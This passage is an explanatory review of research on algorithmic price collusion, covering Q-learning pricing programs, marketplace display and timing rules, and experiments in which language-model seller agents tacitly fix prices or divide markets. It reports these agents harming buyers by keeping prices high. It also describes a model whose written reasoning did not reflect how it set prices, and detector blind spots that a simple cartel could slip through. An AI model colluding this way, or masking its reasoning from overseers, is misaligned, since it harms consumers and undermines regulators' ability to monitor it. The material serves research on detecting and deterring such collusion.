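Suppose each coffee stand runs a program of the first kind and can charge only a high price or a low one. Each stand earns 10 a day when both charge the high price and 6 when both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 16 and the other earns 2. At each update, a program moves its estimate for the price it just charged a tenth of the way towards the profit it earned.

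1. Both stands are charging the high price when one program happens to try the low price. It earns 16 and sticks with it. The other program now does badly at the high price and soon switches too.
2. Both now earn 6. Say that each program's estimate is 12 for the low price and 9 for the high one. The low estimate falls to 11.4, then 10.9, and so on. The high estimate stays at 9, because neither program is charging that price.
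3. After seven updates, the low estimate has fallen to 8.9. Both programs switch to the high price, earn 10 each and have a reason to stay there.
4. Sooner or later one of them tries the low price again, and the cycle restarts.

Neither program needs any information about the other. But the third step works only if both switch together. If the programs update at different times, the first to try the high price does so while its rival still charges the low one. It earns 2, its estimate for the high price drops from 9 to 8.3, and it goes back to the low price at its next update. The rival earns 16, so its estimate for the low price goes up, which moves it further from switching.

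The experiments fit this explanation. With 20 possible prices and 100 runs per setting, the collusion index rose with q, with hardly any collusion when q was low. Conjeaud and colleagues also let a pair of programs with two prices update together 100,000 times, then desynchronized their updates. Before the change, the pair alternated between periods of high and low prices. Afterward, their estimates kept falling, and they ended up charging the low price most of the time.

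Online shops have little reason to change their prices at exactly the same moment, so this kind of coordination seems unlikely there. But in repeated auctions everyone has to bid in the same round, which strengthens the suspicion that batch auctions could help learning programs coordinate.

Coordination also depends on the type of learning program. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied pairs of programs that choose between a high and a low price in the same round and see only their own profits. They proved that two such programs don't coordinate in the long run if both never stop making some random choices. If the random choices fade away, the programs sometimes coordinate.

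Two identical programs that never choose at random always end up at the high price, because they never undercut each other. This fits the behaviour of the identical UCB bidders in Sadoune and colleagues' procurement auctions. Douglas and colleagues found that small differences between such programs, or a random choice when two prices look equally good, may not be enough to prevent high prices.

The proof about random choices seems to contradict Conjeaud and colleagues, whose programs never stopped experimenting and still coordinated when they updated together. The results probably differ because the programs average their experience differently. Those in the proof weigh every past round equally, so their estimates eventually settle. Q-learning gives recent profits more weight, so a few bad rounds can always lower the estimate for the low price.

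In both studies, programs coordinated without seeing each other's prices. A rule that only hides prices may therefore fail to prevent coordination when sellers also have to act at the same time.

### Average prices and current prices

Timing mattered much less when the programs could see each other's current prices. The collusion index stayed very high even when q was 0, and the programs still punished price cuts. When they could see only the rival's average price, they needed a high q to coordinate. At low values of q, the index was barely above the level that random pricing would produce.

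Conjeaud and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing one program to cut its price and recording both programs' next 30 price changes. They repeated the test with programs that had learned almost nothing, then used software to group the unlabeled reactions by shape. Programs that had learned to punish all showed a similar pattern in which prices dropped and then recovered. Programs with average prices that had trained out of step reacted much like those that had learned almost nothing.

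An average price probably weakens punishment because it hides the order of the price changes. If a rival charged €3 for half of the period and €2.50 for the other half, the average is €2.75 whether the rival has just cut its price or just raised it again. A program that punishes every such average will also punish a rival that is returning to cooperation. This problem doesn't arise when both programs always update together, because the rival's price can't change between updates and the average equals the actual price.

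These results come from two sellers and only ten runs per setting. The difference between the two designs is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten runs are too few to show precisely how far out of sync sellers must be. A more capable program might also work out a rival's recent moves from a series of averages.

Conjeaud and colleagues recommend that platforms add some randomness to the timing of updates and give sellers figures averaged over time instead of current prices. FuelWatch instead fixes the timing of updates and lets sellers see current prices. Hiding current prices from sellers is difficult because shoppers need them, and a program can usually collect any price that a shopper can see. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest regulating scraping, the automated collection of prices from websites.

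### Sellers that react faster than their rivals

Real sellers also differ in how often they can change their prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one did so daily, and two did so weekly, early on Sundays. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

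An example shows how a difference in speed can raise everyone's prices. Two shops buy a medicine for €5 a box and sell 200 boxes a day between them. They split the customers equally when their prices are the same, and a shop loses 10 customers to the other for every 10 cents more it charges. If both set their prices at the same time, the competitive benchmark price is €6, and each earns €100 a day.

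Now suppose one shop sets its price on Sunday and the other can respond within the hour. The slow shop knows the fast one will respond to any price, so a low price would win it few customers. Its best choice is €6.50, and the fast shop's best response is €6.25. The slow shop earns €112.50 and the fast shop about €156. Customers pay more even though neither shop has punished the other or given up any profit to cooperate.

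Brown and MacKay estimated that average prices at the five retailers were about 5% higher than if all five had set prices at the same time. Profits were about 10% higher, and consumer surplus, which is what the purchases are worth to shoppers minus what they pay, was 4% lower. The estimate is rough because it assumes that all five retailers had the same costs and uses Google searches to approximate their market shares.

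One proposal is to ban pricing programs from basing prices directly on rivals' prices, while still letting sellers change prices as often as they like for other reasons, such as a rise in demand. Limits on scraping or storing rivals' recent prices might be easier to enforce. Another proposal is to regulate how often sellers may change prices, which could make everyone set prices simultaneously again.

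That last idea conflicts with Conjeaud and colleagues' results, in which simultaneous updates helped programs coordinate. A rule-maker can avoid the conflict by controlling what sellers see, because a fast seller gains little from its speed if it can't see its rival's current price. In the study's most competitive settings, both programs updated at random times, equally often on average, without seeing the rival's current price.

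Brown and MacKay (2025), *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, later showed that a fast seller can push up prices even when its rival is too simple to cooperate. The fast seller keeps its price at a fixed proportion of the slow seller's. The slow seller tries small price changes and keeps going in whichever direction raises its profit. Because the fast seller follows every change, the slow seller gains few customers when it lowers its price and loses few when it raises it, so customers appear to hardly care about price.

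In their example, the competitive benchmark is 1 and the joint monopoly price is 2. The slow seller ends up charging 1.73 if the fast seller can react instantly, and 1.33 if the fast seller reacts halfway through each pricing period. In one simulation, prices settled after about 20 rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands. So the slow learning of Q-learning programs does not guarantee that a market is safe, at least if one seller has a speed advantage and sticks to its rule.

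### Showing shoppers the cheaper product

A marketplace also decides which products shoppers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) tested two rules that give more exposure to sellers that cut prices. In the main experiments, two Q-learning programs each sold one product that cost it 1. The marketplace showed some shoppers both products and the rest only one.

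Under the simple rule, shoppers who see only one product see the cheaper one. This works well in theory if the sellers compete, because each must undercut the other to be seen. But two patient sellers can charge the same high price and let the marketplace pick between them at random. A seller that undercuts wins every shopper until its rival responds, and after that neither makes any profit. Johnson and colleagues' calculations suggest that collusion is harder to sustain under this rule than when shoppers see both products. But it can still last at any δ above 0.5, and these programs had a δ of 0.95.

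Shoppers also lose choice. In this model, hiding one of two equally priced products hurts them as much as raising both prices by μ × ln 2, where μ measures how different the products are. The loss is equivalent to a price rise of 0.17 when the products are fairly different (μ = 0.25), but only 0.03 when they are close substitutes (μ = 0.05).

Without any display rule, the programs charged 1.68 for the fairly different products, compared with a competitive benchmark of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Applying the simple rule to every shopper cut that price by 7%, or about 0.12, which was too little to make up for the lost choice. For close substitutes, it cut the price by 8%, or about 0.14, from 1.74, and shoppers were much better off. But when the marketplace applied the rule to fewer than about a third of shoppers, the price of close substitutes rose.

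### Protecting the seller that cuts its price

Johnson and colleagues' second rule also takes past prices into account:

1. The seller with the lowest price gets the display slot.
2. It keeps the slot in the next period if it hasn't raised its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set amount, which was 0.30 in the main experiments.
3. Otherwise, the slot goes to whoever is cheapest.

This makes it hard to punish a seller for undercutting. No seller in the experiment could charge less than 1, so a seller that held the slot at 1.30 could never lose it. If products were fairly different and all shoppers saw only the slot, that seller would earn about 0.283 per period. Two sellers that took turns in the slot at the monopoly price would each earn 0.276 on average. Each would therefore rather take the slot for itself, and patience only makes that permanent advantage more attractive.

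The programs responded strongly. The table shows the results with the simple rule applied to every shopper, and with the second rule applied to the share of shoppers that worked best, which was 96% for fairly different products and 99% for close substitutes. The consumer surplus figures account for the loss of choice.

| Products | Rule | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly different | Show the cheaper product | −7% | −7% |
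| Fairly different | Protect the price-cutter | −18% | +25% |
| Close substitutes | Show the cheaper product | −8% | +35% |
| Close substitutes | Protect the price-cutter | −15% | +75% |

The best results overstate what a marketplace could expect, because it wouldn't know in advance which share of shoppers to choose. Johnson and colleagues also fixed the share at 70% and tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. For fairly different products, the second rule helped shoppers in 68% of the combinations, compared with 13% for the simple rule. With three sellers, the second rule helped in 98% of combinations and the simple rule in none.

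Both rules can fail if they leave the programs with too little to learn from. When the second rule applied to every shopper, prices rose sharply again because a seller without the slot had no customers and so earned the same over a wide range of prices. The same problem arose when the marketplace protected the price-cutter too generously. When the programs knew who held the slot, the gain in consumer surplus for fairly different products rose from 25% to 50%. A marketplace that uses such a rule should therefore tell sellers exactly how it works.

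Protecting one seller also makes it harder for newcomers to compete, because even a more efficient seller can take the slot only by undercutting the holder by more than 0.30. And if the slot depends only on price, sellers may lower quality to save money. Johnson and colleagues present their rules as evidence that display rules can help, not as finished designs.

### Letting the marketplace learn the rule

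In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Mibuari and colleagues used a learning program to find a display rule that sets a maximum price and shows shoppers every seller at or below it. The marketplace's program tried different rules, letting two Q-learning sellers adapt to each one over 50,000 rounds before measuring consumer surplus.

The marketplace's program had to wait for the sellers to adapt before it was rewarded, because a rule that hides expensive sellers looks bad at first, when shoppers have lost choice but prices haven't yet fallen. When Brero and colleagues instead rewarded the program in every round, while the sellers were still adapting, its rules did no better than Johnson and colleagues' second rule. With the wait, consumer surplus came close to the highest possible level. Both sellers charged the lowest price that covered their costs, and shoppers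 could see both products. The method worked just as well when the marketplace couldn't see inside the sellers' programs.

The simplest version of this rule is a price cap, since a seller above the maximum makes no sales. It even pushed prices below the competitive benchmark. As with other price caps, sellers can't stay in business if their costs rise above it. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' costs from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67, the fixed maximum did very badly.

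A maximum price that moved with the sellers' current prices worked better, but only after special training. During the scoring rounds, Brero and colleagues replaced the sellers' prices with random ones 40% of the time, so that the program learned not to hide every seller when prices were unexpectedly high. The resulting rule displayed more high-cost sellers and still reduced collusion considerably when costs stayed at 1. In exchange, the marketplace has to accept somewhat higher prices, because it can't tell from a high price alone whether a seller is colluding or has higher costs.

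Price-cutters can also be protected without hiding any sellers. In Banerjee (2026), *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, an organiser asks buyers to commit in advance to buying at a price well below the recent one. The seller that accepts the lowest qualifying price gets those customers for a fixed time, while other buyers shop as usual. If a rival then starts a price war, the price-cutter still has its committed customers.

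Banerjee tested this with Q-learning sellers that use neural networks instead of tables. The scheme reduced their prices from 11.8% to 6.2% above the competitive benchmark, removing about 47% of the excess. When the two sellers had different costs, it removed about 36%. Banerjee also forced trained sellers to make a qualifying price cut. The cut lost them money without the scheme but made them money with it, which supports the explanation that protection from punishment lowered prices.

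The reduction is much smaller than the learned display rules' best, but shoppers keep their full choice and sellers don't face a cap. The scheme needs buyers willing to commit, so it suits things that people or companies buy regularly, such as fuel or generic medicines, better than one-off purchases.

### Are the programs just learning badly?

A common objection is that these programs aren't colluding. Conjeaud and colleagues report that Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to a lack of exploration. On this view, the programs stop experimenting too early to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Conjeaud and colleagues also cite work in which more advanced programs earned more than Q-learning programs without colluding. Epivent and Lambin found that ordinary Q-learning programs punish price increases as well as cuts, which would be unusual for a cartel.

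Banerjee's simulation partly addresses this. When a rival raised its price by two steps on the price grid and held it there, the sellers raised theirs by a little over one step on average. When a rival cut its price by two steps, they cut theirs by about three quarters of a step. This is much closer to how a firm would protect a high price. But the sellers still use a form of Q-learning, so the result doesn't show that other kinds of program would behave this way. The sellers also received a summary of the rival's recent price movements and could choose to match or follow the rival, which may have made the pattern easier to learn.

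The objection about exploration is stronger for programs that can't see any prices. Many of them do reach high prices because they learn badly, but their owners may have little reason to fix this. Douglas and colleagues point out that the programs that reliably avoid coordination cost their owners money, because they never stop trying prices that have already proved bad. More exploration doesn't always help buyers either. In Conjeaud and colleagues' experiments, it first reduced collusion, but beyond a point it raised the index again simply because the programs chose high prices at random more often.

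The cause matters to a rule-maker mainly because it determines which remedy works. If programs punish each other, hiding current prices or protecting price-cutters should help. If their prices drift upwards together without the programs seeing each other's prices, hiding prices has no effect, but staggering their updates helps.

Cho and Williams (2024) take the objection further in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*. They model two sellers that can't communicate, don't care about the future and can't carry out punishments. Prices still rise to the monopoly level from time to time.

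Each seller in the model tries to estimate whether its rival's price moves with its own. Suppose that each seller has no costs and sells 30 units, minus two for every euro of its own price, plus one for every euro of its rival's. A seller will end up charging €10, the competitive benchmark, if it expects its rival's price to stay the same, and €15, the monopoly price, if it believes its rival will match it euro for euro.

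Small random changes normally keep the two prices from moving together, but occasionally both rise at once by chance. Each seller then starts to infer that the other is following its price and raises it further, which appears to confirm the inference for both. The increases stop near the monopoly price, the two prices no longer move together, and both gradually return to €10. On a chart, this would look like a cartel followed by a price war.

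Cho and Williams conclude that high prices alone can't prove collusion. This is a serious problem for a court looking for an agreement, but less so for a marketplace, which can change its rules without proving intent. The sellers in the model learn from each other's prices, so hiding those prices should stop them from forming the mistaken belief. The episodes didn't recur when Cho and Williams made the sellers treat the rival's price as fixed, and they faded as the number of sellers grew.

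### Why a marketplace might prefer high prices

Display and timing rules depend on the marketplace wanting lower prices, but many marketplaces earn a percentage of sales. In Johnson and colleagues' main experiments, both display rules reduced revenue per shopper, so a marketplace would gain only if lower prices attracted more shoppers. With the second rule, the number of shoppers would have to grow by about 0.3% for every 1% rise in consumer surplus if the products were close substitutes, and by 2% if they were fairly different, which is a lot to expect. A marketplace that charges a fixed fee per item sold would need much less growth, about 0.05% and 0.3% respectively, because shoppers buy more when prices are lower.

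Brown and MacKay similarly conclude that a marketplace that cares mostly about sellers' profits has a reason to give some sellers faster pricing tools than others, since this raises prices without anyone organising a cartel. If the marketplace also sells its own products, it has a reason to keep the fastest tools for itself.

AI shopping agents, which choose products on a buyer's behalf, could make the conflict worse. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a marketplace with six sellers of different quality and one shopping agent. The marketplace learned how much weight to give sellers' payments when ranking products. The sellers learned how much to pay and how aggressively to word their product descriptions. The agent tended to pick products near the top of the list, as several language models had done in earlier tests.

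Consumer surplus fell by 37% compared with a baseline in which the marketplace ranked products by quality and sellers didn't manipulate their descriptions. When only the marketplace learned to exploit the agent, it fell by 27%. When only the sellers did, consumer surplus rose by about 10%, because the better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on promotion. The sellers' tactics still helped buyers when payments made up two thirds of the ranking, and harmed them only when the marketplace ranked products entirely by payment.

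The simulated shopping agent was a formula with fixed biases, not a language model, and the harm disappeared when Affonso removed the biases. Better shopping agents would therefore solve much of this problem. But they wouldn't give a marketplace that depends on sales commissions a reason to adopt rules that lower prices. Where lower prices don't bring in enough new shoppers, a regulator would probably have to require such rules. The regulator could check compliance without inspecting any seller's software, because the marketplace runs its own ranking and decides when price changes take effect.

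## Language-model sellers: instructions compared with enforced rules

A Q-learning program can't follow written instructions, so an owner who wants it to compete has to change how it learns. For a language-model agent, the simplest agent-level measure is an instruction not to collude. Recent experiments have compared such instructions with rules that cost colluding sellers money. The rules mostly worked much better, but in one experiment a plain instruction brought prices down almost to cost.

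### How the wording of a prompt changed prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for their Q-learning programs. In each period, each agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the period before. It then wrote its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not mention cooperation.

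Every agent's top priority was to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt stressed profitability, adding that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". Another stressed undercutting. It encouraged aggressive experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions of 300 periods with each prompt. Prices ended above the competitive benchmark under both prompts, but they were much higher under the profitability prompt, where joint profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents with the profitability prompt also answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more, so the hint about undercutting did not supply missing knowledge. The agents reached these prices within 300 periods, so they don't need the long training that Q-learning programs need.

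The agents' notes give some idea of what kept prices up. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. Three fifths of the 221 came from agents with the profitability prompt. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of finished sessions, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The agents' plans therefore influenced their prices, but each effect was less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so one sentence explains little of the excess.

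Neither prompt looks unlawful. In an example that Fish and colleagues reproduce, a merchant asked ChatGPT whether it would collude, and it firmly said no. A merchant might also try several wordings and choose the most profitable one without knowing that it works by keeping both sellers' prices high.

### Two firms that divide a market

Sellers can also collude on how much they produce. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin et al., 2024), language-model agents ran two firms that could both make the same two products. In the clearest case, one firm could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

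Suppose each product's price is $100 minus half the total quantity on sale. If each firm maximises its own profit given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 units of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. The agents soon divided the market in much this way without exchanging messages.

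In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment 90 times under each of three conditions. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others. In one condition, the agents simply maximised profit. In another, every prompt also contained a notice prohibiting coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production.

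In the remaining condition, the firms faced sanctions set out in a "governance graph". This is a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them:

1. A firm starts in good standing.
2. If the evidence suggests collusion, it receives a warning, which costs nothing.
3. If the problem continues, it pays a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200.
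4. As a last resort, it has to stop producing for a fixed time, such as five rounds.

Firms could also regain good standing. One program, the Oracle, looked for violations by comparing the firms' quantities with fixed thresholds. It checked whether the quantities changed together or stayed unusually similar, and whether any firm dominated a product or specialised. Another program, the Controller, imposed the sanctions and could make only the moves listed in the file. Neither program used a language model.

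The study scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the competitive benchmark. A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation was more than 2.5 times the benchmark.

| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average score of GPT-5 Mini pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 50.0% | 71.1% | 2.93 |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.60 |
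| Enforced sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% | 2.07 |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six combinations of models. The written prohibition improved results for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but worsened them for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

The threat of sanctions was not enough on its own. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The agents under sanctions also received more guidance than those under the prohibition. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own standing and its rival's, with advice to diversify across products. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines rather than the repeated advice.

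### What the detector has to get right

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which sanctions deter a firm that cares only about profit:

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of a sanction, S is what it costs the firm and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, colluding earns about $356 more a round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, so the detector has to catch at least 56% of collusive rounds. A 100% fine takes the whole $1,800, and catching 20% is enough.

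This assumes that the detector never fines a firm that competes. Suppose the fine is 35%, and the detector fines firms in 80% of collusive rounds and 40% of competitive ones. Colluding then costs $504 a round in expected fines, and competing costs $202. The $302 difference is less than the $356 gain from colluding, so the fines no longer deter collusion. Raising the fines would restore the deterrent, but firms that compete would also pay more.

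The Oracle's task was easier than a real regulator's because it had exact data on every quantity, and the researchers had set its thresholds for a market whose costs and demand they knew. Even so, its measures of concentration and specialisation would not detect a simple cartel. If both firms in the example cut their output of both products by 20%, prices would rise to about $71 and each firm would earn about $1,586. The run would still score zero because the firms' market shares and product mix would not change.

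The same measures can also count low prices as collusion. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. In the example, a total output of 85 units gives a price of $57.50. That is lower than the price under competition, but the run would still count as severe.

This matters for the main finding because the study scored its runs with measures that the Oracle also used. The fall from 50.0% to 5.6% is good evidence that sanctions stopped firms from dividing the market. It is weaker evidence that buyers paid less, since the main results cover market structure and profits but not prices. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that.

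What agents write before they act can give a regulator useful evidence, but a regulator can't rely on it alone to avoid these problems. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model's written reasoning openly stated an intention to cooperate, but did not accurately reflect how the model arrived at its prices. The model whose reasoning was most accurate in that respect still priced above the competitive benchmark.

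### A warning, a penalty and a new seller

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compares a warning with two other measures in the pricing market used by Fish and colleagues. The agents used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and each prompt was run seven times under each measure. The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties.

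The table shows the results for agents with the profitability prompt. Garra calculates the collusion index from prices instead of profits.

| Measure | Average price | Competitive benchmark | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 57% |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.47 | 8% |
| Random new seller | 1.33 | 1.39 | −37% |

The regulator kept a running total of each seller's overcharges to calculate expected damages. In each period, it carried forward 90% of the previous total and added 15% of the seller's new overcharge, which is the number of units sold times the amount by which the price exceeded the competitive benchmark. It then multiplied the total by a probability of detection, which rose when prices stayed high or increased, and subtracted the resulting expected damages from the seller's profit.

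If both sellers charged the monopoly price for a long time, each would earn about 33.8 per period before the penalty. The penalty of 16.3 would leave each with 17.4, less than the 22.3 each would earn by competing. But the penalty is much milder at lower prices. Two sellers that held their prices 40% of the way from the competitive benchmark to the monopoly price would keep about 26.9 each.

The agents could therefore still have colluded profitably under the penalty, but they did not. They didn't know the penalty formula and saw only their reduced profits. More capable agents might work out how much they could overcharge. The regulator also has to know the competitive benchmark, which is simple to calculate in a simulation but hard to estimate in a real market.

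The new seller was a program that chose a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in each period. Adding a seller makes any market more competitive, so Garra recalculated the benchmark, which fell from 1.47 to 1.39. The added competition therefore accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.41 drop in price. The agents' prices fell below the new benchmark, so the agents were probably failing to find their most profitable price. Agents with the undercutting prompt priced at 1.40 without intervention, which was already below the original benchmark.

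A regulator can't create such a seller just by changing a setting, because someone has to supply real goods at that price. The experiment used one model and seven runs per case, so it indicates reasonably well which measures work better, but only roughly how much better.

### Mixed agents and more sellers

Garra's new seller disrupted a pair of identical agents, but real competitors may use different agents from the start. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same pricing market in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* to test which differences between agents weaken collusion. The researchers repeated each test ten times, using agents that ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers.

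Two agents instructed to value future profits settled on prices 22% above the competitive benchmark. When one was instead told to care only about the current period, the figure fell to 10%. In one typical run of this mixed pair, the short-sighted agent charged 1.60 and its patient rival charged 1.65. At those prices the short-sighted agent earns about 13% more than its rival, so a seller that keeps its price lower is not necessarily at a disadvantage.

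When both agents were patient but only one could see the other's past prices, prices were 7% above the benchmark. Keppo and colleagues see this as support for the RealPage settlement. The support is indirect because the settlement restricts data for every landlord using the software, while the experiment withheld past prices from only one of two sellers.

Prices also stayed close to the benchmark when a language-model agent competed with a Q-learning program. They were 2% above it if the program had stopped learning and 8% above it if the program was still learning. But two language models of different sizes colluded about as much as two identical ones. The larger model held a high price, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow. Giving each seller a different language model may therefore add less variety to a market than it appears to.

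Adding sellers eventually weakened collusion, though by less than the study's headline figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with 1.47, the competitive benchmark for two sellers. In this market the benchmark is

p = c + μ/(1 − s),

where c is the cost of a unit, μ measures how different the products are and s is each seller's share of potential customers. As more sellers join, each one's share falls, and so does the benchmark.

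| Sellers | Average price | Benchmark for that number of sellers | Price above that benchmark | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 36% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 3% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for their market. With four, prices were about as far above the benchmark as with two, though they took much longer to settle. With five, prices did not settle within 1,000 periods, and the study reports only the lowest final price, so the average was probably higher. Adding sellers does eventually help, but a marketplace shouldn't assume that four or five language-model sellers will compete.

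### The instruction that worked

Keppo and colleagues also tested an instruction that told agents to avoid collusion but not how, this time with GPT-5-mini. Without the instruction, two patient agents charged 2.31, 57% above the competitive benchmark. With it, they charged 1.04, 29% below the benchmark and just above the cost of 1. This effect is far larger than that of any enforced rule in the other experiments, although it rests on only five runs.

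GPT-5-mini does not seem to have been very good at finding profitable prices. The agents had been charging 2.31, which is above even the monopoly price of about 1.93 and earns each seller only about 7% more than competing would. At 1.04, each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit. GPT-5-mini agents that cared only about the current period also priced close to cost, without any instruction about collusion. A model whose prices swing so easily between extremes may react more strongly to wording than one that calculates its best price.

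The choice of model can't fully explain why this instruction worked and the written prohibition in the governance-graph study didn't, because GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the prohibition. The difference may lie in what the agents had to do to obey. A seller that sets a price can lower it, but a firm in the two-product market has to make more of a product that its rival makes more cheaply. The prohibition also told each firm to maximise its own profit. If a firm responds by producing much more of its cheaper product, that product's price falls, but the study would score the firm as more collusive.

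Garra's warning differed from the other two texts because it mentioned monitoring and penalties without directly telling the agents to stop. An agent whose top priority is long-run profit can treat a possible penalty as one more cost. Nobody has tested all three texts with the same models in the same market, so these explanations are only plausible guesses. The experiments do show that an instruction can have a large effect in one market and little or none in another, so an owner would have to test it in each market where the agent works.

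### What training teaches

A developer could try to build restraint into the model itself. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) studied what small language models learn about pricing from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes profitable actions more likely. They trained the models against different rivals, then tested whether the resulting agents would punish a price cut. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared the other seller's next price in the two versions.

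Training the smallest model against a copy of itself taught it only to add about 0.5 to its cost, whatever its rival did. This brought its price, which had been far above the monopoly price, close to the competitive benchmark. But when Tran and Yu multiplied every price and cost by ten, the competitive markup rose to about 4.7, and the model still added 0.5.

Other rivals led the model to keep its prices high. It learned that undercutting was unprofitable against a seller that always copied the model's last price. Two copies of the resulting agent each charged about twice their cost and earned 50% more than they would have by competing. Neither responded to a price cut, so either could have gained by undercutting the other.

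The model learned to match price cuts when it was trained against a rival that often undercut the monopoly price. Two copies of this agent also charged about twice their cost and earned almost the same profits. But each matched a 10% cut in full, which made the cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Two firms that trained the same model just to cope with a cheating rival could therefore end up in a cartel when their agents competed with each other.

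The two pairs look identical on a price chart, but protecting price-cutters from retaliation would help only against the pair that matches cuts.

Tran and Yu also found that most untrained models don't punish price cuts, even when they write about price wars. Of the nine they tested in the pricing market, only GPT-5.2 clearly did, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly from sellers' prices moving together. This is weak evidence of punishment, because a seller that maximises only its current profit also lowers its price when a rival does, though by less.

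Restraint may be as hard to teach reliably as punishment was. The models almost never tried the full price war that would have deterred the cheating rival, so they didn't learn to use it. They did learn when Tran and Yu forced a price war into a tenth of their responses to cheating. But in three of the four main training runs, the models used it only in situations like those in which they had practised it. A developer who teaches a model to compete in a few simulated markets could likewise find that it doesn't compete in markets unlike those.

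An owner might also undo the training easily. When Tran and Yu added a "reference price" to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained agents charged that price instead of the one they had learned. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, which may generalise better and be less affected by such additions. Nobody in these experiments trained a model specifically to avoid collusion, so the results show only how such training could fail.

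### Who has a reason to use each measure

The best argument for enforced rules is that owners choose the agents, and many owners profit from high prices. The instruction that worked so well on GPT-5-mini would have cost the agent's owner about nine tenths of the competitive profit. Keppo and colleagues doubt that firms would adopt it or that regulators could check whether they had. An enforced rule applies whatever prompt the owner uses. If fines make collusion unprofitable, owners also have a reason to look for prompts that avoid it.

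But a rule works only where somebody runs the market and can see what happens in it. Agents may negotiate supply contracts privately, or sell through websites whose operators don't want to fine anyone. A disposition trained into the agent applies in those markets too. It can also take effect before any harm occurs, and it doesn't depend on a detector whose errors sometimes lead to fines for the wrong firm.

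Training could be useful without reaching every agent, because collusion needs more than one willing seller. In Keppo and colleagues' two-seller market, a single short-sighted agent more than halved the excess price. A few developers supply the models behind many firms' agents, so changing one popular model could affect many markets. These developers don't directly receive the extra profit when a customer overcharges, but they compete for customers who compare results, and a seller that loses money with a restrained model can switch to another. Fines for collusion would reduce the temptation to switch in markets that have them, but a firm that sells mainly in markets without them would still have a reason to switch.

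## Language-model agents: message channels and changes of partner

In most experiments on language-model sellers, the agents cannot message each other, and the same agents stay in the market until the end. A real marketplace may let its agents exchange messages, and sellers will enter and leave. Its operator can restrict what agents write and influence how long the same agents keep meeting, but both measures have complications.

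### Sellers with a group chat

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* put five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, into a simulated metals market. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could post or change one offer, and the market paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. A buyer who bid $91 and a seller who asked $89 would trade at $90. Each agent could trade one lot a round, so a session could produce at most 150 trades.

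In ten sessions, each seller could also send one message a round to all the other sellers, who read it before the next round. Ten other sessions had no such channel. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and their instructions did not suggest using the channel to fix prices. Another language model, which did not see the messages, read the sellers' private reasoning and scored how much each seller was trying to coordinate.

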